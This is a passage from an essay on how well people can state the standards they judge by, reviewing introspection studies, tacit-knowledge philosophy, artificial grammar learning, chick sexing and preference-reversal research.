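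Some of the apparent lack of insight may also come from asking people to produce numbers. Researchers can instead ask them to pick out their own policy from a set that includes other people's. *Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* also describes a test of this kind, in which 32 doctors tried to pick out their own policies from those of their contemporaries. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than those researchers had fitted to their behaviour. This could be because they knew their policies well and recognised both versions easily, or because they recognised neither.

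Morris and colleagues also object that the older studies assumed everyone weighs all the attributes and adds them up. This assumption held for only 40% of Morris and colleagues' own participants. The older studies may therefore have compared some people's accurate reports with an inaccurate model of how those people decided. They also relied mostly on small groups of students.

### A hundred choices between homes or films

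Morris and colleagues ran five studies with 1,144 people, of whom 723 made choices and 421 tried to work out how somebody else had chosen. In the first two studies, people chose between pairs of hypothetical rental homes, using a table that listed nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The third study used real films, described by attributes such as plot, dialogue and cinematography, and participants had to watch the trailer of one of the films they had chosen.

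Participants each made 100 choices and had to wait seven seconds before each one, which encouraged them to read the table. They were told to pay attention to how they were choosing, but not that they would have to report it. Afterwards they rated how much they had cared about each attribute on a 100-point scale, ticked the attributes they had cared about at all, and named the one they had used most.

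Participants also reported the method they used to choose. Instead of weighing every attribute and adding up the results, a person can use one of three common shortcuts: judge by one attribute alone, count several attributes as equally important and leave out the others, or note only which home is better on each attribute, not by how much. People can combine some of these, and Morris and colleagues distinguished six possible methods. For each person, the researchers estimated which method and weights best explained the 100 choices.

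| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, new choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 237 | 251 | 235 |
| Mean correlation of stated and fitted weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| Leaving out people who used a single attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| Only the three most heavily weighted attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Named the whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

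Around half the people in the home studies, but only 15% in the film study, used a single attribute. Someone who chose every home by size needed only to say "size" to get a perfect correlation, and most such people could do this. Including them raises the average correlations only slightly. Accuracy was also high for the three attributes people weighed most, so they did not score well merely by knowing which attributes they had ignored. However, a correlation across three numbers is a crude measure for any one person.

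People were less accurate about their method. They described it correctly two or three times as often as random guessing would, which is right one time in six, but more than half still got some part of it wrong. Those who had used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't. If the checker is like them, she may correctly tell the manager that promises and warmth both matter, but wrongly say that she balances one against the other.

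Accuracy also varied widely around the average, from near perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested whether traits explained these differences, including attention, reasoning ability, experience of such choices and how introspective people considered themselves. None reliably predicted accuracy. A manager therefore couldn't identify the employee with the most reliable account by asking employees how introspective they are.

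Ericsson and Simon allow that a person can recall a general procedure if she knew what it was and used it throughout. This may explain why many people in the studies by Morris and colleagues answered a general question well even after a long series of choices. Recall was easier in these studies because participants knew they should watch how they chose, the format never changed, and many used a very simple method. The checker has fewer of these advantages, since she is busy reading letters and has no reason to monitor herself.

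### Choosers, observers and experts

The remaining two studies tested whether choosers knew anything about themselves that others couldn't work out. Nisbett and Bellows had asked observers to guess from a description of the facts. Morris and colleagues gave each observer much more information by showing them one person's choices, and the observer then reported that person's weights and method. The researchers paid observers, but not choosers, a bonus for accurate answers.

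Choosers still did better than observers, with an average correlation of 0.80 against about 0.63 for homes, and 0.57 against about 0.32 for films. They were also 24% to 35% more likely to name the whole method correctly. Nisbett and Wilson had said that a person's report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess, and these reports were. Nisbett and Wilson could reply that the choosers merely remembered which attributes they had looked at. But the choosers were also better at reporting how they had combined the attributes, which is hard to describe as anything but process.

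A chooser might also have answered from something she knew about herself before the study, such as that she hates small homes. Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the full explanation. People with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate about their own choices, and observers who were demographically similar to the chooser did no better than other observers. These checks are indirect, because someone can know that she hates small homes without having rented many, and her neighbour of the same age may love them. Morris and colleagues accept that they haven't ruled the possibility out.

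The observers' average correlation of 0.63 means that a stranger who studied a person's choices between homes could recover much of her standard without asking her. If the checker is off sick, her past verdicts are a reasonable substitute, at least when her standard is simple.

Morris and colleagues then described the home studies to 147 decision scientists and asked them to predict the results. On average, the experts predicted a correlation of 0.44 between stated and fitted weights. Only three predicted 0.80, and none predicted more. Senior faculty were the most pessimistic, with an average of 0.32. On average, the experts predicted that 36% of people would describe their method correctly, which was almost exactly right. So the scepticism that grew out of the 1970s experiments seems too strong for weights, at least in choices of this kind, and about right for methods.

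*Quantifying accuracy and bias in motive introspection* extends the comparison to motives. Across five experiments with 2,191 people, researchers compared how much people said they wanted various outcomes with the preferences their choices revealed. Reports and choices were strongly correlated, and people again did better than observers. When the researchers shifted people's social preferences, the reports changed accordingly. This is hard to explain if people recite a fixed theory of themselves, though they could also have noticed that their choices had changed and inferred their new preferences from that.

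The same experiments found that people whose motives differed from their own standards tended to give biased reports of how much they cared about helping others. A criterion for judging something wrong often has a moral side, unlike a preference for large kitchens. An examiner who believes that handwriting shouldn't affect marks has a motive to say that it doesn't affect the marks she gives. If a manager asks for her rule, she may state the one she wishes she followed.

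### Weights stated after fourteen choices

Cash and Oppenheimer used a different method, which they call the Knowledge of Weights paradigm. They worried that a hundred choices would tire people and push them into simplistic rules, so they asked for only 14, each among three options described by six attributes. After choosing, participants said what percentage of their decision-making each attribute had accounted for. The researchers estimated the weight each person gave each attribute with a statistical model, which used the pattern across the whole sample to make up for the small number of choices.

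Cash and Oppenheimer found average correlations between stated and fitted weights of about 0.5 for homes, jobs, colleges and romantic partners, and 0.39 for songs. These are much lower than the figures from Morris and colleagues, but the correlations measure different things. Morris and colleagues took one person at a time and checked whether the attributes she rated highest were the ones that affected her most. If most people care more about size than about the kitchen, she can do quite well by giving that usual order. Cash and Oppenheimer took one attribute at a time, such as commuting distance, and checked whether people who claimed to give it more weight than other people really did, so knowing the usual order doesn't help.

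Fourteen choices also aren't enough to determine anyone's weights precisely. Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who chose exactly according to their stated weights, and even they had average correlations of only 0.59 to 0.65. Most of the gap between 0.5 and a perfect score therefore comes from the limits of the measurement. Real people did fall short on another measure, because their stated and fitted weights predicted different choices 14% to 17% of the time, compared with 6% to 7% for the simulated people.

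For homes, the fitted weights predicted about 93% of people's choices and the stated weights about 82%, where guessing would get 33%. But the fitted weights had an advantage, because they were derived from the same choices they were predicting. When 239 people returned a day or two later and made new choices, the earlier fitted weights predicted 84% of them and the earlier stated weights 82%. A manager who has only a dozen or so of a checker's verdicts might do almost as well by asking the checker as by fitting a model.

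In both sets of predictions, though, Cash and Oppenheimer used the fitted model to determine which level of each attribute a person preferred, for instance whether she wanted a larger or a smaller home. The stated weights supplied only the importance of each attribute, so asking alone would not have produced quite this result.

People were almost as confident about their weights for songs as for homes, although their reports about songs were less accurate.

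### Why wrong weights can predict well

A success rate of 82% sounds like evidence that people know their weights, but weights can be wrong by a fair amount and still give mostly correct predictions. The checker's case shows how. Her stated weights for promises, warmth and clarity were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and her fitted ones 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. Suppose that the three attributes are independent of one another and on the common scale described above. The scores that the two sets of weights give to the drafts then have a correlation of

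r = (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1) / √[(0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) × (0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1²)] = 0.43 / √(0.38 × 0.54) ≈ 0.95

This correlation is between two scores for each draft, whereas the earlier 0.98 was between two short lists of weights. It is high because both formulas give higher scores for the same three virtues, so a draft that does well on all three scores high under either formula, and one that does badly on them all scores low.

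The formulas give different results for drafts with mixed qualities. For example, a draft might be two standard deviations warmer than average and one clearer, but make promises that are one standard deviation less realistic. The stated weights give it a score of −0.5 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.3, which is above average. The fitted weights give it −0.7 + 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.2, which is below average. If the checker rejects everything below average, her stated rule passes a draft that she would reject.

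When the scores follow a normal distribution and the cut-off is at the median, the two formulas classify a share arccos(r)/π of the drafts differently, where r is the correlation between their scores and the angle is in radians. For a correlation of 0.95, this is about 10%. If both formulas reject the worst 30%, as the checker did, they disagree on about 9% of drafts, and her stated weights catch about 85% of the drafts that her fitted weights reject. That is good enough for many purposes, but a shop that sends thousands of replies a day could make hundreds of wrong decisions, concentrated among drafts that are good in some respects and bad in others.

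A colleague who knew nothing about the checker's weights could still predict her judgments fairly well. If the colleague gave promises, warmth and clarity a third each, the resulting scores would correlate at 0.79 with hers, and the two would agree on nearly 79% of drafts with the cutoff at the median score. Most of the predictive accuracy therefore comes from knowing which attributes matter and in which direction. Before treating successful prediction as evidence that a person knows her own weights, researchers should check how much better her stated weights predict than equal ones.

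### When the attributes are already on the page

In the studies of weights, the researchers supplied the attributes. Participants saw "kitchen quality" in every table and again on the form where they reported how much it had mattered. They didn't have to notice that kitchens affected them, separate the kitchen from the rest of the home, or find a word for it. The checker has to do all of this herself when she derives the rule "Reject any reply that promises something we may not deliver" from a hundred letters. She has no list of attributes to consult, so she could leave out a stiff greeting that put her off.

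Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may be less aware of an attribute's influence when nobody presents it explicitly, and that people may weigh attributes differently in life than in tables. They also assumed that each person kept the same weights and method throughout, which would poorly describe someone still working out what she wanted. They argue that errors in their models would mostly make people look less accurate than they are. That may be true of the choices they studied, but we can't infer from it how accurately people would report their standards for judging an essay or a letter.

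One of Cash and Oppenheimer's studies shows that people's choices from a table of features can be a poor guide to how they judge the things themselves. Participants chose between three songs described by features such as tempo, length and how danceable they were, then listened to the songs. Excluding participants with a tie for favourite, only 40% gave their highest rating to the song they had chosen, compared with about a third expected from random picks. Someone could accurately report how she weighed tempo and length and still know little about what she enjoys in a song.

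The best evidence for the manager's purposes would come from asking people to explain their choices before they see a list of attributes, then scoring the explanations against the choices. Before showing participants any of the scales, Morris and colleagues asked them to describe in their own words how they had chosen, but they didn't analyse the answers in their paper.

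## The view that people know more than they can say

*Characteristics of dissociable human learning systems* (Shanks and St. John, 1994) points out that few people outside linguistics can state the grammatical rules that supposedly underlie their speech. For example, someone checking a draft reply strikes out "Let me explain you the delay", although she would have accepted "Let me tell you the reason." If her manager asks what rule the sentence breaks, she will probably answer that it just isn't English. Linguists have a partial rule that short native verbs, such as "tell" and "give", can take the person directly after them, while longer verbs of Latin origin, such as "explain" and "donate", mostly can't. The checker has followed this pattern since childhood without having heard of it.

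On the tacit view, a skilled person knows much of her standard the way she knows the grammar of her language. Her verdicts are reliable, so she must know something, but she can say little about it when she tries. Evidence that she does not put her standard into words is often weak evidence that she cannot.

### Acting well without consulting a rule

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle, in *The Concept of Mind* (1949), attacked the idea that doing something intelligently means first considering a rule and then acting on it. Suppose the checker could judge a draft intelligently only by first consulting her rule about promises. She can consult a rule well or badly. To do it well, she has to see that this rule applies to the draft, that the one about refunds doesn't, and that "we hope to deliver by Thursday" counts as a promise. If that requires another rule, about which rules to apply, then applying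 that one well requires yet another, and she never gets to judging the draft. So at some point she must judge well without first consulting a rule.

This regress shows that people cannot get all their skill from rules they have in mind, but a rule could still describe the skill. Ryle himself observed that people could spot fallacies before Aristotle set out the rules of correct reasoning.

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson rejected Ryle's larger conclusion, that knowing how to do something differs in kind from knowing that something is the case. In "Knowing How" (2001) they argued that a person who knows how to ride a bicycle knows that a particular way of riding is a way for her to ride. They answered the regress by denying that people must contemplate a fact before acting on it. Someone who turns a doorknob and pushes shows that she knows this will open the door, even if she hasn't thought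 about it.

Even if Stanley and Williamson are right, their view doesn't help the manager. The checker may know that her way of telling cold replies from warm ones works. But Stanley and Williamson allow that people grasp such a way practically, by being disposed to act on it, so she may be able to identify it only by saying "like this" and sorting a few more drafts. Their argument concerns what kind of knowledge she has, and a person can know a fact without being able to describe it in a way that would help anyone else.

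### From the cues to the whole

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, tried to explain why people can't put some of what they know into words. In *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), he wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example was that we can pick a familiar face out of a crowd without being able to say how.

According to Polanyi, a person attends *from* certain cues *to* the whole they form. A blind man using a stick feels pressure in his palm but attends to the kerb at the other end. Similarly, the checker attends from a reply's short sentences, stiff greeting and missing apology to its coldness. She is aware of these details only through the impression they create. If she focuses on them, she may lose the impression, as a pianist may stumble when she thinks about her fingers.

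Ericsson and Simon would advise the manager to ask the checker about one draft while it is fresh in her mind. This may not be enough on Polanyi's account, because the question makes her focus on details that she normally uses without focusing on them, and the details she then notices may not be the ones that led to her judgment.

Polanyi discussed a difficult case for his slogan. Police can help a witness build a likeness of a suspect by offering her a collection of noses, mouths and hairlines to choose from. She can then communicate much of what she couldn't describe. Polanyi replied that she must still match the pieces to her memory, and that she can't say how she does so. That is true, but applying any rule takes some unstated skill, including the rule about refund dates, so the need for such skill can't explain why coldness is much harder to put into words than refund dates.

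### Three reasons for silence

Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, came to the subject by studying how scientists in the early 1970s learned to build a new kind of laser. Learning to build it seemed to him more like learning a language than gathering pieces of information. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins recalls that he had never heard of Polanyi until a referee told him he was writing about tacit knowledge. He later decided that his earlier work had confused three kinds of tacit knowledge.

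Relational tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could state but don't, perhaps because they are keeping secrets or don't realise what somebody else needs to be told. Much of what the laser builders had to learn from one another was of this kind. In the shop, the checker may reject every reply that offers Monday delivery because the warehouse closes on Sundays, without realising that her colleague doesn't know about the closure.

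Somatic tacit knowledge depends on the human body and brain, and the standard example is balancing on a bicycle. According to Polanyi's formula, for a given angle of imbalance, the rider must steer into a curve whose sharpness is inversely proportional to the square of her speed. Nobody learns to ride from this formula, because nobody can calculate fast enough while falling. But an engineer could use it to build a machine that balances, which Collins counts as one way of making knowledge explicit.

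Collective tacit knowledge depends on living among other people. Machines can take over much of a master baker's work, for example, but Collins thinks they cannot judge how far a loaf may depart from the ideal and still be acceptable. He makes the same point about martial arts. A fighter could win by hitting his opponent over the head with a baseball bat, but it would not be a right move, because the criteria for a right move belong to the group. Whether a reply to a customer is too cold likewise depends on how people currently write to one another, and the answer will change as those habits change.

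These kinds help separate three claims that people often make in the same words. "She can't tell you her standard" may mean that she hasn't said it, in which case a patient conversation should be enough. It may mean that she can't find the words, though a researcher who studied her might. Or it may mean that nobody can say it. Collins makes this last claim only about collective knowledge, and even there he adds "as far as we can foresee", because someone may yet explain social life. He holds that people could in principle make the other two kinds explicit.

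Collins also stresses that the three kinds usually occur together and feel the same to someone who lacks them. A new colleague who can't reproduce the checker's verdicts can't tell from that failure alone whether the checker left out a fact about the warehouse or the experience gained from a lifetime of reading letters.

His view of what machines can't do now looks weaker than his classification. Language models can grade a letter for tone, which they learned from enormous amounts of human writing rather than from a written rule for coldness. Their success shows that a machine can pick up some collective standards, but it is little evidence about whether anyone can state them.

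### Hidden rules for strings of letters

Natural language is a poor test of the tacit view because researchers don't control what a speaker has heard or know for certain which rules she follows. In the 1960s, the psychologist Arthur Reber made a miniature grammar to avoid these problems. An experimenter draws a network of points and arrows, with a letter on each arrow. A string is grammatical if it can be spelled by following the arrows from the start to an exit. One commonly used grammar, with the letters M, R, T, V and X, allows MTTVRX, VXVT and VXM, but not MVRTR.

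Participants first study a list of grammatical strings, often told only to memorise them. The experimenter then reveals that the strings followed rules and shows them new strings, some of which break the rules. The experimenter asks them to accept or reject each new string and to say what the rules are.

In Reber's 1967 experiment, participants classified 79% of 44 new strings correctly but couldn't state the rules. He concluded that they had unconsciously worked out the structure of the grammar. They were in the same position as the checker with "explain you", except that the experimenter knew the right answer.

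In 1978, Reber and Allen measured the shortfall better by asking participants to justify their verdicts as they went along. Shanks and St. John report that participants justified only 821 of 2,000 verdicts, or 41%. Nearly a third of those justifications cited the first two letters of the string. Suppose that participants were right whenever they gave a reason and guessed the rest, getting half of them right. Their overall accuracy would then have been 0.41 + 0.59 × 0.5, or about 71%. They actually scored 81% after one kind of training and 72% after another. So even on the most generous assumption about their reasons, they knew something they didn't say, although the margin is very thin for the second kind of training.

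In 1989 Mathews and colleagues interrupted participants during training and asked them to explain to an imaginary partner how to tell good strings from bad. Other people then judged strings using those instructions and did worse than the participants who had given them. The instructions left something out, but we can't tell from the experiment whether the participants were unable to state it or didn't think to mention it.

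### Marking the fault

Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1984), in *A case of syntactical learning and judgment*, thought researchers had been asking for the wrong thing. Fifty students studied strings from a grammar like Reber's, and another 15 served as controls. At the test, participants had to underline the part that made a string grammatical if they accepted it, or cross out the part that made it wrong if they rejected it.

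The researchers used these marks to build a set of rules for each participant. The rules were narrow, and many were only roughly right. Suppose someone always crosses out the pair RT, and eight of the ten test strings that contain it are ungrammatical. Her rule isn't in the grammar, but it leads her to judge eight of those ten strings correctly, and a few dozen such rules could produce an overall score of about 79%. Dulany and colleagues found that the participants' rules predicted their judgements "without significant residual", meaning that unconscious knowledge of the grammar wasn't needed to explain any statistically reliable part of their performance.

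If the checker is like these participants, she judges coldness by a collection of small rules, such as one against "as previously stated", rather than by a single hidden rule. That would explain why she goes blank when the manager asks for a general principle. She could still answer if the manager asked her to cross out the offending words in each draft, which is the kind of question Ericsson and Simon recommend.

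However, crossing out part of a string falls far short of stating a criterion. Perruchet and Pacteau (1990), in *Synthetic Grammar Learning*, point out that a participant who crosses out the T in MVRTR may think that T is never allowed, that it can't come fourth, that it can't come next to last, or that the pair RT or the pair TR is wrong. The researcher has to choose an interpretation. Participants also marked the same strings they were judging, so someone who rejected a string on a vague feeling still had to cross out something and may have picked a plausible-looking part afterwards, as Nisbett and Wilson would expect.

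Reber and two colleagues objected in 1985 that unconscious knowledge could guide people's marks as well as their verdicts. In *On Consciousness in Syntactic Learning and Judgment*, Dulany, Carlson and Dewey (1985) rejected the methodological criticism, stressing that they had assessed people at the moment of judgement and hadn't relied on recall. That addresses the concern about forgetting, but people might still sense where a fault is without knowing what it is. Editors often do this when they put a wavy line under a phrase and write "awkward" in the margin.

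Perruchet and Pacteau then tested directly what participants had learned, and found that it was mostly which letters go together. They gave some students 20 grammatical strings to study and gave others only the pairs of letters in those strings, in jumbled order. Nobody could work out a grammar from the jumbled pairs, yet the second group judged new strings as well as the first, leaving aside strings with a wrong first or last letter. In another experiment, some of the faulty strings contained a pair that the grammar never allows, while others contained only permissible pairs in the wrong places. Each score was the percentage of faulty strings people rejected minus the percentage of good strings they wrongly rejected, so guessing would score 0. Participants scored 22 for forbidden pairs and 7 for misplaced ones.

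Students could also recognise the letter pairs they had studied. When another group rated pairs for familiarity, only 3 of the 25 studied pairs seemed less familiar than any of the new ones. Perruchet and Pacteau used these ratings to simulate judgements of whole strings. The simulation did about as well as people, except that people were also sensitive to how strings began and ended.

### Two conditions for a fair test

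Based on such studies, Shanks and St. John set two conditions that an experiment must meet to show that people are unaware of what they know.

Their information criterion requires the experimenter to ask about the information that actually drives the performance. In their example, a study by Pawel Lewicki and colleagues, people searched for a target in one of the four quarters of a screen. Its positions on four of every six trials determined its position on the seventh. People became faster at finding it and slowed down when the rule changed, but none could say which four trials mattered. Lewicki and colleagues counted people as aware only if they could report a complete sequence. But the sixth trial alone was a useful clue. If the target had just appeared in a certain quarter, it was twice as likely to appear next in two of the quarters as in the other two. Somebody who had noticed only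 this would have become faster and could have said why, but would still have counted as unaware.

Their sensitivity criterion requires the test of awareness to detect all the relevant conscious knowledge, or at least as much of it as the performance measure does. An open question such as "What are the rules?" tests memory without cues, and people recognise many things they can't recall unaided. They may also think the question asks only for proper rules, and leave out the occasional pair of letters they remember.

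Dienes, Broadbent and Berry devised a test in 1991 that comes closer to meeting this condition. They showed people the beginning of a string, such as VXT, and asked which letters could come next. The answers revealed more than people had volunteered in free reports, and enough to account for their judgements of whole strings. Shanks and St. John conclude that the evidence for unconscious learning of grammars is weak. People mostly learn fragments, which they can consciously retrieve with the right cue.

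Altmann and colleagues had participants study letter strings and then judge sequences of musical tones from the same grammar, with a tone in place of each letter. Studying the letters improved accuracy by about five percentage points, although nobody had heard the tones during training. People could have learned abstract rules, but they could also have remembered only pairs and triples of letters and looked for a way to match tones to letters that turned the new sequences into familiar fragments. Shanks and St. John suspect that people had learned something simple, such as that the first two symbols can't be the same, and could have said so if asked. This is a guess, but it would be easy to test.

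These criticisms considerably weaken Reber's claim that people unconsciously know a grammar, but they do much less to weaken the claim that people can't state their standards. Shanks and St. John say that people often perform better than they can explain, and they think this matters for applied psychology. They deny only that it proves the learning was unconscious. The manager wants the checker's knowledge in a form that a colleague can use, whether or not it is conscious, and an open question brings out only part of it.

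The more a test of awareness resembles the task itself, the better it detects what people know, but the less it resembles asking them to state a criterion. Someone asked "Could M come next?" twenty times gives twenty more verdicts, and somebody else still has to find the pattern in them. Dienes and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear whether a forced-choice test measures explicit or implicit knowledge.

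### Sexing day-old chicks

In the letter-string experiments, people study for only a few minutes, and the rule has no importance to them. Chick sexing, by contrast, is a profession, and it has a reputation for skill that its practitioners can't explain. Commercial egg producers want to remove male chicks before spending money on feed, but the visible differences between the sexes on the first day are tiny. Professionals sort about 1,000 chicks an hour with more than 98% accuracy. According to *The art of chicken sexing* (Horsey, 2002), they say that in many cases they have no idea how they decide. The Last Word on Nothing's *Thank God It's Sexy Friday* repeats a remark that one sexer had heard from a colleague: "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

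In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) tried to find out what professional chick sexers were seeing. Biederman had puzzled over published photographs of chicks' genitals for almost two decades without finding any difference between the sexes. The researchers watched and interviewed Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years, and asked him to circle the critical area in each photograph. He circled a bump about the size of a pinhead. They compared the bumps and saw that the male's bulged outwards and the female's was flat or hollow. They sketched the two shapes, and Carlson agreed that these distinguished the sexes.

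They then wrote a one-page instruction that took about a minute to read. It described where to find the bump and how its shape differs by sex, with a male's looking round, like a ball or a watermelon, and a female's looking flat or pointed, like an upside-down pine tree. Students and academics with no experience of chicks judged 18 photographs by intuition, and half of them read the instruction before judging the photographs again in a new order. Five professionals judged the same photographs.

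| | Correct on the 18 photographs | Correct, weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before instruction | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after instruction | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Novices who took the test twice without the instruction got slightly worse, falling from 59% to 54%, so practice doesn't explain the improvement. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. Across the photographs, the correlation between novices' and professionals' accuracy was 0.21 before the instruction and 0.82 after it.

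This result does not show that a minute's reading can replace decades of experience. The photographs came from a study of rare and difficult types, and they flattened a shape that professionals can explore on a live chick by varying the pressure of their fingers. All five professionals misjudged one female whose hollow bump looked rounded from the camera's angle. Anyone relying on shape would tend to make the same mistake, which probably explains part of the high correlation. The novices also learned nothing about holding the bird, which takes considerable dexterity.

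The professionals estimated that a trainee needs two or three months to reach 95% accuracy and two to six years to reach her best. Those last few percentage points matter a great deal on the job. One hatchery in the 1960s paid a sexer one cent for each correct chick and charged her 35 cents for each mistake. At 1,000 chicks an hour, a sexer with 95% accuracy would lose $8 an hour and one with 99% would earn $6.40. Trainees spent the extra years largely on learning rare types. One sexer counted 45 for each sex, and another had heard that there were more than a thousand. Biederman and Shiffrar think that professionals recognise these types individually, because the simple difference in shape isn't visible in them. They suggest that an album of labelled photographs would speed up the learning, but a sentence about watermelons can't replace the examples in such an album.

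The study is most useful for showing how the researchers found words for what Carlson knew. He had not been hiding a formula, and some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of the professionals recalled seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked the results. Carlson could point to the right spot, two psychologists found the contrast, he recognised it when they drew it, and novices then used it successfully. Interview methods for experts try to do the same thing more systematically. For the common types of chick, other people could easily use the sexers' knowledge once somebody had put it into words, even though the sexers found it hard to do so themselves. A skilled person's inability to state her standard, even after 50 years, is therefore poor evidence that no one can state it.

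But the psychologists could check a proposed cue against the chick's actual sex as well as the experts' judgments, because a chick could be cut open when sexers disagreed. The manager can check a proposed rule for when a letter is too cold only against people's judgments, which vary from reader to reader and from year to year. Chick sexing therefore tells us little about Collins's collective knowledge. That is where the claim that a standard can't be stated is most plausible, and where Spangher and colleagues have tried to measure how much of people's preferences written criteria miss.

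## The view that standards are formed in the act of judging

The checker had no view on apologies that admit legal fault until she found one in the forty-first draft she checked and rejected it. If the manager had asked for her rule just before that draft, she could not have mentioned such apologies, however honest and articulate she was.

According to the fourth view, people often misstate their standards because they have only part of a standard before they see the cases and work out the rest while judging. The modest version of this claim, that new cases expose gaps in any standard, is hard to deny. The bolder version is that people often have no standard on a question until someone asks it, and that the way they are asked helps determine their answer. This version comes from research on constructed preferences, which are preferences that people form when asked for them.

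Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* introduces the idea with a comparison that Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler drew in 1990 between people stating their values and three baseball umpires. The first umpire calls pitches as he sees them, much as a person might report a body temperature with some error. The second calls them as they are, the way a person would state a fact from the multiplication table. The third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Tversky and Thaler thought the third umpire's view best fitted the research on preferences.

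### Two rankings of the same bets

Theories of rational choice usually assume that a person's preference between two options doesn't depend on how somebody asks for it. Someone who would rather have A than B should also put a higher price on A. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, set out to find bets for which people would break this rule. One of their pairs was:

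| | If you win | If you lose | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe bet | 99% chance of $4 | 1% chance of losing $1 | $3.95 |
| Long shot | 33% chance of $16 | 67% chance of losing $2 | $3.94 |

The average result is what a player would make per game over many games. For the long shot, it is 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94. A person who cared only about averages would have almost no reason to favour either bet.

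In the first experiment, 173 students chose between the bets in each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time, imagined owning a ticket to play each one, and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but they put the higher price on the long shot in 88% of cases. Of the students, 127 priced the long shot higher in every pair in which they had chosen the safe bet.

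Lichtenstein and Slovic argue that people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting it downwards to allow for the chance of losing. Adjusting too little causes only a small error when the prize is $4 and the bet is worth $3.95, but it can cause a large one when the prize is $16. On average, the students asked for 7 cents less than the safe bets were worth and $3.56 more than the long shots were worth. People choosing between two bets have no obvious amount to start from, so the prize influences them less.

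In a further experiment, 66 students considered 49 pairs of bets and gave the same attributes different weights depending on the task. They chose the safe bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger loss, but only 34% of the time when it carried the smaller one. The difference in losses had no such effect on the prices they offered. The relative size of the prizes correlated with those prices (0.55) but not with the students' choices (−0.03).

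Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In the first experiment, students who chose the safe bet then priced the long shot higher 83% of the time, while those who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher only 6% of the time. If each student had one fixed preference, random slips could produce such a lopsided result only if the students had chosen almost at random. But they rated most of their preferences as more than slight, and they rated the preferences they later reversed just as strong as the others.

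Lichtenstein and Slovic also had 14 students play for real money, with a roulette wheel, after choosing and pricing each bet three times. One of them had to choose between a 35 in 36 chance of winning 400 points and an 11 in 36 chance of winning 1,600. He chose the safe bet all three times and priced it at 400 points each time, but he priced the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. In an interview afterwards, Lichtenstein asked whether he was satisfied with his bids and choices, and he said yes. If he stood by all his answers, somebody could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safe bet he preferred, and buy that back for 400. He would lose 150 points without playing either bet.

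In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic repeated the experiment on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. For a typical pair of bets, 87% of the gamblers who chose the safe bet put a higher price on the long shot. As Slovic recounts, the economists David Grether and Charles Plott then designed a study to discredit the finding. They offered special incentives, let people say they were indifferent, and considered whether people behaved oddly because the experimenters were psychologists. The reversals persisted. Two later teams did eliminate them, in markets where people made the same decisions repeatedly, got feedback and paid heavily for being inconsistent.

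Those markets don't show whether people had a true preference all along. They may have discovered it through practice, or they may have adopted a consistent policy to stop losing money. Either way, they became consistent only after repetition and penalties, and few people who check drafts or mark essays lose money for contradicting themselves.

The gambling studies support the bolder version of the view only up to a point. The student with the roulette wheel was very consistent within each task, so he may have had two standards, one for choosing and one for pricing, and might have described each correctly. Slovic cites an experiment in which about 90% of reversals came from a mismatch between choosing and pricing, and 10% from preferences that ran in a circle. The researchers also matched the bets closely, so that a small influence could tip the decision, whereas a reply that gives a customer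 somebody else's address is wrong however the manager puts the question.

### Weights that move

The same thing happens outside gambling. Suppose the checker cares most about realistic promises and second most about warmth, and has two drafts, one with more realistic promises and one that is warmer. According to *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people favour the option that is better on the most important attribute more often when they choose between the two than when they put a money value on each or adjust one until it is as good as the other. Rating the options on a scale gives results in between. So the checker may choose to send the draft with more realistic promises, but give the warmer one a higher mark out of ten. *Goal-Based Construction of Preferences* proposes as an explanation that people rely more on the most important attribute when their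 goal is to tell options apart than when it is to make them equal.

*Evidence Accumulates for Individual Attributes during Value-Based Decisions* (Lee and Hare, 2021, preprint) compared rating with choosing in six datasets about snacks. Models that let an attribute's importance differ between the two tasks predicted people's choices, response times and confidence better than models that kept it the same. This is indirect evidence that importance depends on the task, because a more flexible model has more ways to fit the data. If it holds up, a manager who collects people's scores and then asks for their rule for rejecting things may be checking a correct answer against the wrong judgements, because the rule describes their rejections and not their scores.

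Choosing between options can also change how people rate them. Lee and Holyoak (2021), in *Coherence Shifts in Attribute Evaluations*, asked people to rate 100 snacks from 1 to 100 for overall appeal, pleasure and nutrition. They then chose between the snacks in 50 pairs and rated all the snacks again. For the 50 people analysed, the typical gap in overall appeal between a chosen snack and the rejected one moved 2.8 points in the chosen snack's favour. The gap in pleasure moved 1.0 point in the same direction, and the gap in nutrition moved 0.6, which is small enough to be chance.

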